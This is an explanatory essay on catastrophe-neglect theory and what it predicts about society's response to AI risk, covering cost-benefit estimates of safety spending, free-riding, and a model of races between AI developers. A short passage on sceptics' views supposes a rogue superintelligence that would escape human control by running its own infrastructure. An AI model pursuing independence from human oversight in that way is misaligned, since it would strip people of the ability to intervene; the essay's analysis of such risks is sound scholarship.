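# What catastrophe-neglect theory predicts about society's response to AI risk

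## What does catastrophe-neglect theory say, and what does it predict for AI?

Catastrophe neglect means doing less to prevent a very large, rare disaster than its expected harm (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) would justify. Economists, psychologists, political scientists and lawyers have each tried to explain why societies neglect dangers such as asteroid strikes and engineered diseases. "Catastrophe-neglect theory" is a label for these explanations together. No single author holds it as a doctrine, and some of the explanations can be right while others are wrong.

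Most of the ideas appear in the work of two American legal scholars. Richard Posner, a federal judge who applied economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004, which includes a chapter on why so little is being done about catastrophic risks. Jonathan Wiener, a professor of law and public policy at Duke University, reviewed that book and later gave his own account in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). Edward Parson recounts in *The Big One* (2007) that Posner mentioned super-intelligent machines that might attack or enslave humans, but set them aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. Artificial intelligence (AI) is therefore a fairly clean test of Posner's explanations, since he did not shape them to fit it.

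### What counts as neglect

Posner proposed a rough way to detect neglect, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides what a society spends each year against a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would make sense. In Parson's account of the asteroid case, annual spending was about $4 million. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life, so the spending implied a yearly probability of about 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability of such a strike was about 1 in 250,000, some three thousand times higher.

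Parson accepted the conclusion about asteroids but not the general method. The calculation compares total spending with total expected loss, but a sensible decision depends on what the next dollar would buy. If no available measure can lower the probability of a disaster, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero, however terrible it would be. The right amount is also far below the expected loss if a cheap measure can remove the danger. Showing that people neglect a risk therefore requires showing that they are failing to take a workable precaution, as well as that the expected loss is large.

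Calling society's response to AI risk "neglect" also requires a view about how large the risk is. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible can see thin safety laws as sensible. Anyone can check the predictions below without settling that question, because they concern what people do.

Writers on the subject also switch between four kinds of neglect without distinguishing them: too little attention, concern, spending or binding action. Attention, or salience, is how often the press, the public and officials think about a danger. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked, which can be high even for a danger they hardly ever think about. Binding action means laws or treaties that carry penalties. Posner complained in 2004 that catastrophic risks received less attention than the federal deficit or gay marriage, and that nobody had even estimated what share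 of federal research money went to protection against them. Yet he also reported that federal spending on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism had risen from under $600 million in 2002 to more than $2 billion in 2003, while other catastrophic risks went unfunded. The response to AI could be just as uneven. A country might discuss the danger daily and fund a research institute on it, yet pass no rule that binds a developer.

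### Four explanations

Posner sorted the causes of inaction into cultural, psychological and economic factors, according to the contents list from the bookseller Powell's. Predictions are easier to check if the causes are sorted by who fails to act: those who would have to pay, the public, elected politicians, and officials.

Economists explain the neglect of catastrophes by looking at the incentives of those who would pay to prevent them. Protection from a worldwide disaster is a global public good, which means everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. This invites free-riding, or leaving others to pay. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, expressed the problem as MSB(M) > MPB(M) in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Here M is the effort that goes into prevention, MSB is the value to society of a little more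 effort, and MPB is its value to whoever makes the effort. Posner gave the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami as an example in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*. Small and poor countries may put off protective measures in the hope that richer ones will pay, and the richer ones may hesitate because paying would reward the delay. Governments would free-ride even if they were perfectly informed about the danger.

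The psychological explanation, by contrast, is that people misjudge the risk of rare disasters. They use the availability heuristic, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases* describes as judging how frequent or probable an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Rare disasters offer few examples. An asteroid exploded over Siberia in 1908 and destroyed a circle of forest 50 kilometres wide, but impacts of that size come once every few centuries, so almost nobody remembers one. Posner thought that people also tend to dismiss low probabilities altogether, which weakens political support for precautions. According to the summary of his argument in WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), he also thought that science fiction, which is full of catastrophes that never arrive, lulls audiences into underrating real ones.

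Even politicians who understand the risk have reasons not to act. A disaster that strikes on average once a century has about a 4 per cent chance of falling within any given four-year term, so a leader who skips the precaution will probably leave office before anyone notices. This is why Posner thought that limited terms shorten politicians' horizons. The political scientist Daniel Drezner also observes that leaders can earn credit for handling a crisis but almost none for preventing one, because voters rarely ask what would have happened otherwise. In the United States, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness.

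Officials, by contrast, must choose among far more risks than they can handle. Posner suspected that they set a high threshold of attention and ignore whatever falls below it. Drezner adds that very few organisations have disaster prevention as their main purpose. The result can be a mandate gap, a risk that no public body has both the duty and the power to manage. In the United States, for example, agencies propose rules, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House then works with them to weigh costs against benefits. That office has very little say over which problems the agencies take up, so a danger that no agency has chosen never gets weighed. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), a proposal for reform, calls the process "almost entirely reactive". But Wiener noted in 2005 that the White House budget office had begun to send "prompt letters" urging agencies to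 adopt useful new rules.

### The commons and the uncommons

Free-riding can't fully explain why societies neglect catastrophes, because they solve many shared problems despite it. Wiener's 2005 review of *Catastrophe* makes this point through the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared pasture or fishery gains by taking more until the resource collapses. Many commons survive because users notice rising prices or shrinking catches, agree on limits, watch one another and punish cheats. Even large societies have agreed to limit pollution. Wiener cites the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals known as CFCs. Both are hard to reconcile with the economist Mancur Olson's prediction that people will fail to provide collective goods.

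Wiener uses "the tragedy of the uncommons" to mean the misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks. Repeated, visible losses can save a commons because they warn its users while there is still time to adjust. With rare catastrophes, there may be no gradual worsening to act as a warning, "only a sudden, rare, annihilating event". A society cannot learn from an event it has never had, and it may not survive the first one. Wiener therefore bases the case for acting in advance on this inability to learn from experience, rather than on uncertainty itself, which many ordinary risks also involve.

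He names three sources of neglect. The "unavailability heuristic" is the reverse of the availability heuristic, in that people neglect a risk because no examples come to mind. "Mass numbing" means that people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. "Underdeterrence" means that the threat of lawsuits and penalties does too little to deter those who create the risk, because a large enough catastrophe would leave no working courts in which to sue them. He also expects experts to worry more than the public about uncommons risks, which surveys can test. The public usually worries more than experts about familiar, vivid risks.

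The distinction between the two kinds of problem is less sharp than their names suggest. Societies can learn something from catastrophes they did not live through, for example by studying old asteroid impacts. They also don't always learn from smaller losses. Leigh points out that SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all shown that new diseases could spread quickly, yet in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity. Wiener also cautions advocates of precaution to consider the unlikely disasters that their own remedies could cause. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might split it into several pieces that are more likely to hit.

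### Six predictions for AI

Applied to AI, the explanations yield six predictions. Each one is of some use only if a possible observation would count against it.

1. Companies and states will underprovide safety. This follows from free-riding, because a developer who makes its system safer bears the cost while competitors and strangers share the benefit. The evidence against it would be developers that repeatedly give up large profits for safety when no law or customer requires it, or states that pay heavily for protection whose benefits fall mostly abroad. A single generous gesture would not be enough.

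2. People will disbelieve the risk or rank it low. Surveys would tell against this if most people both found an AI catastrophe plausible and named it, without prompting, among the most important problems facing their country. A public more worried than the experts would contradict Wiener in particular.

3. Attention will fade after a surge. Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle. News coverage and legislative activity that held steady for years would count against it, though the test weakens if fresh incidents keep restarting the clock.

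4. Politicians will gain little from prevention. The contrary finding would be candidates who win votes, money or office by backing precautions before any great harm has occurred, or who lose them by standing in the way.

5. No agency will own the risk. One public body with a legal duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, and the power to stop a dangerous system, would refute this for the country concerned. An institute that can only test and advise would not.

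6. Strong action will come only after a disaster. Some insiders already expect this. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and business. Several described existing governance as highly reactive and thought that better systems would have to wait for a disaster of some size. The sample was small and grew out of the researchers' own contacts, so it records a belief among practitioners and does not show that the belief is true. Costly, binding rules that a government adopted on the strength of forecasts or minor incidents would count against it.

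Until a disaster happens, weak action fits the last prediction, but it also fits the view that there is little risk to act on. Only early and strong action can settle the matter, by showing that the theory is wrong.

The predictions are also separate enough that one can fail while others hold, which helps to tell the explanations apart. If the public were deeply worried about AI but little was still being done about safety, psychology would explain less than free-riding or electoral incentives. If a country with no serious rival still did nothing, free-riding would be the weaker explanation.

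### Two rival expectations

Some scholars instead expect societies to do too much about frightening risks. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when a risk stirs strong emotion, people tend to disregard how unlikely the harm is. He and the economist Richard Zeckhauser report two experiments in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011). In one, people said how much they would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in water, and the amounts did not change between versions in which the risk differed tenfold. In the other, people asked for no more money to accept a certain electric shock, painful but harmless, than to accept a 1 per cent chance of one. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think that governments, which answer to the same public, neglect probabilities in the same way. In a discussion paper, they also describe an "action bias", which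 grows stronger when those who respond to a risk can take credit for it. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth prediction, at least when voters can see the precaution.

The political scientist John Mueller makes the historical version of this argument. In *Simplicity and Spook* (2005), he argued that exaggeration of foreign threats has been common since at least 1945. In *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism*, he argued that the costs of terrorism very often come mostly from fear and the reaction to it. Fear also does not reliably fade. The Cato Institute's *Public Opinion Counterterrorism Policy* likens the fear of terrorism to Cold War fears of domestic communists, and concludes that how long a threat will linger in people's minds is even harder to explain than why it caught on. If AI is like these cases, we should see widespread alarm and heavy-handed rules, out of proportion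 to the danger, before any disaster.

Much of this is compatible with neglect. According to Parson's summary of the research, people tend to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but tend to overestimate them when the risk is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded. Sunstein also thinks availability can lead to either neglect or overreaction, and suggests in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that reminders of real cases can cure neglect. Most of the standard examples of overreaction, such as shark attacks and terrorism, began with an event that people could picture. The Cold War is harder for the theory to explain, because people were alarmed for decades about a war that never happened. Mueller himself suspects, in PRIO's *The Dangers of Alarmism*, that some of that alarm came from having underestimated Hitler in the 1930s, which would make it a lesson from an earlier disaster.

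It is also hard to prove that people are overreacting to a new risk, and for AI there are no past accident figures to judge by. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, past accident figures still showed that flying was safer than driving. But reasonable people could believe those figures no longer applied, as Baruch Fischhoff remarked in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his review of Posner's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

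Stefan Schubert, who has studied how people think about threats to humanity's survival, raises a different doubt, about the forecasters. He argues that they tend to predict that people will walk into a disaster they can see coming, which he calls "sleepwalk bias". Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing that would avert a revolution. Later writers predicted resource shortages without accounting for the effort people would make to avoid them. Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people easily mistake a warning ("this will happen unless we act") for a prediction ("this will happen").

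Schubert allows that societies sometimes sleepwalk into disaster and claims only that forecasters expect it too often. Both sides rely on selected examples. The Montreal Protocol supports Schubert's view, while the collapse of major fisheries, which people saw coming, counts against it. A fair test would need a representative sample of past warnings. For AI, the disagreement is sharpest over the sixth prediction. Schubert's argument implies that societies will act strongly once the danger is plain, which could be well before a catastrophe. Wiener would reply that this type of danger may not become plain in time.

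### Why AI is a hard case

Four features of AI make it hard to predict which of these expectations will hold. First, AI has enormous commercial value, so the systems that create the risk are also the ones their makers most want to build and sell. Second, AI is constantly in the news, whereas most people have never heard of the particle-accelerator accident that Posner worried about. Third, companies and countries are racing to develop it, and each has reason to fear that a pause would give a rival the lead. Fourth, no AI catastrophe has yet occurred from which anyone could estimate the odds or learn what to fear.

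## How much is it worth to people alive today to reduce AI risk?

To say that a society does too little about AI risk, we need some idea of what would be enough. Many writers start from the number of people who could live in the future. If humanity died out, most of the loss would fall on people who would have lived later. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh notes that these people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, and he calls human extinction "the ultimate market failure". On this view neglect is unsurprising, because living people would pay for protection that would mostly benefit people not yet born.

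In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that a government which treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. For example, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley instead ask how much preventing catastrophes is worth to people alive today.

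This question matters more under short timelines, the view that AI able to cause a worldwide catastrophe may arrive within years or a couple of decades, because most of the victims of a disaster in 2036 have already been born, while one in 2150 would kill almost nobody alive today. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 79 per cent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2033 would belong to people alive in 2023.

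Forecasters disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is near the early end. *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, has AI overtaking the best human researchers before the end of 2027, though the group has since moved its central dates somewhat later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in June 2026. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, its median expert expected it in 2050 and its median "superforecaster" in 2047. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

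Even 2050 is within most people's expected lifetimes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at about 40 years. If the arrival of AGI brought a catastrophe, most of the victims would probably be people alive today.

The fact that future people can't vote therefore can't fully explain why governments neglect AI risk. Many living people have no say either. Children can't vote, and only Americans, about 4 per cent of the world's population, can elect the government with the most power over the leading AI developers. But American adults have both a vote and a personal reason to want protection. If they are getting too little of it, there must be another cause, perhaps free-riding among people who all want the risk reduced, or disbelief in the risk.

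### The price of a one-point cut in risk

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists estimate this value by asking people directly, or by studying which products they buy and which dangerous jobs they accept.

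US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Cutting one person's chance of death by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that amount, or $100,000. For about 330 million Americans, that comes to $33 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

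This total is uncertain because the $10 million figure comes from choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a one-percentage-point risk is a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the large one, since output per person in the United States is only about $86,000 a year. At the extreme, the method implies that an ordinary person would pay $10 million to escape certain death. Jones replies that the payment protects perhaps 40 years of life or more, so people could spread it over time. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, the payment comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

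Income limits what people can pay to avoid a risk, but it does not limit what they would demand to accept one. The difference matters for AI because most people did not choose the risk. Asking what they would pay to be rid of it assumes that developers are entitled to impose it.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows what such a reduction in risk would cost. The $100,000 is only its value to people once achieved. Road-safety officials can compare deaths before and after a new seat-belt rule, but there is no death rate to compare for AI, so any estimate of how much each dollar spent would reduce the risk is a judgement.

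### Two estimates of the right budget

Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, these estimates imply that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Someone who expects advanced AI soon would put more of the AI risk in the first decade or two.

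They then propose a programme of precautions against all three dangers. The AI part would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend, on how those systems work inside, and on how to govern them. They project that the whole programme would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They think it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

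If 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people died, each American would have a 5 in 9 chance of being among them. The programme would therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About $510 billion of this goes to people already alive, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test even if only their interests count. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

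The weak point is the assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and suggesting that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This modest-sounding figure is an intuition, not a measurement. On their cautious figures, the programme's costs exceed its benefits if the true cut is below about 0.06 percentage points. Because they calculate costs and benefits for the three dangers together, the result does not show whether the AI part would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

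Jones looks for the level of spending at which one more dollar of protection is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. This meets Parson's objection to Posner's method, which looked only at totals. In its simplest form, the answer is:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and η is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, about 180 for an American ($10 million divided by $56,000). Jones treats 0.01 as a low value for η and 1 per cent as a reasonable benchmark for δ. Multiplying η, δ and V gives 1.8 per cent, so society should spend a little under 2 per cent of its income.

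His fuller model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline case, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also changes the assumptions one at a time:

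| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 5 years, not 10 | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
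| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

All of these are enormous, but larger changes to the assumptions can reduce the best share to zero. Even the first dollar is not worth spending if the risk is 0.1 per cent, or if the risk stays at 1 per cent but spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline. When Jones drew the assumptions at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent, the best share averaged 8.1 per cent. The best share was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. The average isn't quite a recommended budget, because in each run society knows how large the risk is and how well the money works, and real governments don't know either.

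Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to check whether such sums are realistic. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. He concedes there is little reason to think this was the right amount. The response suggests that people will bear large costs for their own safety, but they bore them while the disease was already killing people, as catastrophe-neglect theory predicts.

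### Spending on AI safety today

One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told him that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The most detailed recent count of grants is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the charitable funding platform last updated in November 2026. Its entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The 2026 figure is probably too high, because more than half of it is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving that also covers other catastrophic risks, and because the bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. Jones's 1 per cent is still nearly 170 times larger than the 2026 figure. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion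 in 2026* (2026) implies that the world invests more than $500 in AI for every dollar of these grants.

The bulletin leaves out company and government spending on safety, which could be much larger than the grantmakers' spending. But even if it were ten times as large, the total would be only about $20 billion, or a fifteenth of Jones's 1 per cent. The comparison also sets worldwide spending against a benchmark for the United States alone.

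Such a large gap supports some extra spending more strongly than it supports spending hundreds of billions of dollars. A field that received $570 million in grants in 2025 could not usefully spend $310 billion the next year, because it would need to train researchers first. Some of the best precautions may also require developers' time more than anyone's money.

Grants have grown quickly from almost nothing, but the growth has come from a narrow group of funders. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from newcomers. If ordinary people value a one-point cut in risk at anything like $100,000, hardly any of that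 value has turned into donations yet.

### Why people might want AI sooner

The calculation so far includes only what people could lose. They could also gain a great deal from advanced AI, and some economists and philosophers think these potential gains give people reason to accept a substantial risk.

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. How much risk people should accept depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If a second car or a bigger house adds little to life, faster growth is not worth much danger. Added years of life do not lose their value in the same way, and Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024)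 weakens this conclusion by extending the model to let society pause to work on safety before it deploys the AI, and to let the economy grow from other sources in the meantime.

Bostrom takes the point about longer life much further. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery, since everyone alive will otherwise die, usually within decades. Suppose that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, compared with 40 remaining years without it. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so x must be below about 97 per cent. If successful AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall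 to about 33 per cent.

Society could also delay a launch, so Bostrom asks how long it should wait while safety research lowers the risk. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years, and where the initial risk is low he favours launching at once. The best delay is longer if people discount the future or are wary of risking the life they have. He often favours moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers would learn most from studying the real system. The best delay also differs among people alive today, since those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable.

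This model seems to overstate the harm of delay, at least for short delays. Bostrom treats 40 years of remaining life as a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. If the risk of launching today is 20 per cent, a one-year delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk to about 18 per cent. But he also notes that about 170,000 people die each day, which is roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that death rate, reducing the risk to a little over 19 per cent would be enough.

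In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for "AI accelerationism", which Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says he is examining only one moral perspective, the interests of existing people, and leaving out the value of future generations. Counting years of life also leaves out much that living people care about, such as whether their children will outlive them.

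Under Bostrom's assumptions, the hope of great benefits from AI is a reason to avoid long pauses, but also a reason to spend more on safety research. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about five months of life to someone who expects 40 more years, but 14 years to someone who expects 1,400. People who hope for a very long life should therefore pay far more for any precaution that makes AI safer without delaying it.

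### Is the risk too small or too uncertain to price?

Sceptics object instead that the risk is so small that there is no neglect to explain. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. An AI could do without people only if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making, and people would have many chances to intervene before then. They compare the case for making extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, so invoking one ends reasoned debate about priorities.

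That comparison does not fit the calculations above. Jones counts each death as a loss of $10 million and gives no weight to future generations in his baseline, so his answer falls to zero if the probability is low enough. The disagreement is about the probability. Jones also includes the danger of someone using AI to design a virus far worse than smallpox, which would not require machines to run the economy. Richards and colleagues accept that misuse of AI could cause mass death, so their case against a rogue superintelligence covers only part of the risk Jones considers.

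Richards and colleagues also cite the low spending on precautions against asteroid strikes. Posner took it as a sign of neglect, but they see it as a reasonable decision to concentrate on more pressing problems. To choose between these interpretations, we would need to estimate how likely a strike is and how much the precautions would achieve.

Other sceptics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, do not think anyone can put meaningful probabilities on an AI catastrophe. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. They prefer policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right.

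Existing estimates of the risk are weak. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture cites a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. This variation suggests that many respondents had no settled figure in mind. Experts in building AI also may not be good at forecasting its long-run effects.

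On Jones's baseline figures, spending nothing is right only if the risk over the next decade is at most a few in a thousand, or if money would do very little to reduce it. Sceptics who are confident of either can consistently say that society is not neglecting AI risk. Finding the estimates unreliable is not enough, because a risk that might be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent is still worth paying something to reduce.

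### Leaders' own lives

Some campaigners expect governments to act before any disaster, because an AI catastrophe would kill politicians too. Leaders could wait for a nuclear accident or a terrorist attack before tightening the rules, because they were unlikely to be killed themselves. A single AI disaster might kill everyone, so leaders who understood this would treat it like a threat of war. The campaigners point to nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one.

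The nuclear example is not very reassuring. Once the US government understood what the bomb could do, it built one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but by then atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and the two countries never agreed on terms.

The argument also assumes that leaders believe in the danger. A politician who thinks it is science fiction won't act to protect their own life from it, and polls suggest that people can be told of the risk without believing in it. Even a convinced leader may not choose caution. An elderly leader has fewer years to lose and, on Bostrom's reasoning, more to gain from medical advances that come soon. A leader who expects a rival country to build the same technology anyway may decide that building it first is safest.

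## Do profit and competition make AI safety a neglected public good?

A leader who wants protection from AI may still prefer to free-ride on other countries. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 100, which would otherwise fall equally on 20 states. The world gains a net 90 if any state pays for the measure. But each state's share of the benefit is only 5, so no state pays alone, because it would lose 5.

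States can often solve a problem like this. If three of them split the cost, each pays about 3.3 and gains 5. A large state that would suffer a fifth of the harm gains 20, so it might pay the full cost alone. Every state would still prefer that others pay, but a few willing states are enough to protect all 20.

Now suppose that the states create the hazard themselves. Each state that presses ahead with a risky technology earns 30 and adds expected harm of 100, again spread equally over all 20. It bears only 5 of that harm, so it gains 25 overall, while the other 19 lose 95 between them. If all 20 press ahead, each earns 30 but bears expected harm of 100, leaving it 70 worse off. Yet a state that stopped alone would lose the 30 it earns and reduce its own expected harm by only 5.

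In the first case states fail to buy protection, and in the second they profit from creating the danger. Cooperation is also harder in the second case, because at least seven states must hold back together before each avoids more harm (35) than the 30 it gives up. Even then, any one of the seven would gain by leaving while the other six held back, so they would have to keep watching one another for as long as the technology stayed profitable.

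AI has this second part, but asteroids don't, because nobody profits from making an asteroid strike more likely. Andrew Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture separates the stock of dangerous capability (A) from the stock of defensive capacity (D). For AI, A includes more powerful and more autonomous models, while D includes safety testing, monitoring and research on how the models work. Adding to A brings far more profit and strategic advantage than adding to D. Leigh concludes that the problem is the mix of innovation, not innovation itself. A country could therefore spend record sums on AI but too little on making it safe.

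The example leaves out a technology's benefits to people who did not build it. If each state's AI also brought the other states benefits worth more than 70, say through new medicines, building it would be good for the world as well as for the builder. The example shows only that a builder's profit is a poor guide to whether building is worth the risk.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where most of the prize may go to whoever finishes first. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016.

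Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but a more capable team can take more of them and still win. The larger μ is, the more the result depends on capability and the less a team gains by taking fewer precautions.

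After that, only the winner's safety matters. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams are competing, μ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both start with total safety, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, and since winning is worth 1, it gains about 0.01. The cut also adds a 1 per cent chance of disaster if the team wins, but it wins only half the time, so the expected loss is about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does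 the same for the same reason.

Winning becomes less valuable as safety falls, because the winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. Both teams stop cutting safety at s = 0.5, where the better chance of winning from another small cut would be exactly offset by the added risk of disaster. Each team still has an even chance of winning, as it did at the start, but half of all victories now end in disaster, so the race has cut each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither team can raise its expected payoff by becoming more careful alone.

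With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = μ / (e × n), up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
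|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race always becomes safer when enmity between teams falls or when skill matters more. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

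More surprisingly, ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble than one that doesn't know where it stands. When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so with full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2 it runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. In the model, then, openness between rivals about their capabilities doesn't calm a race. The model doesn't cover openness about safety, such as proof that a rival is being careful.

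These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that skimping on safety causes disasters and that the race is decided once, when the first team finishes. In practice, AI companies have so far released one model after another, often with several close together. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although some safety work makes a product more useful. Still, the model shows that teams can end up in great danger without being reckless or misjudging the risk.

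### When each side would hold back if the other did

Some races are less hopeless than this, because each runner would rather stop if the others did too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

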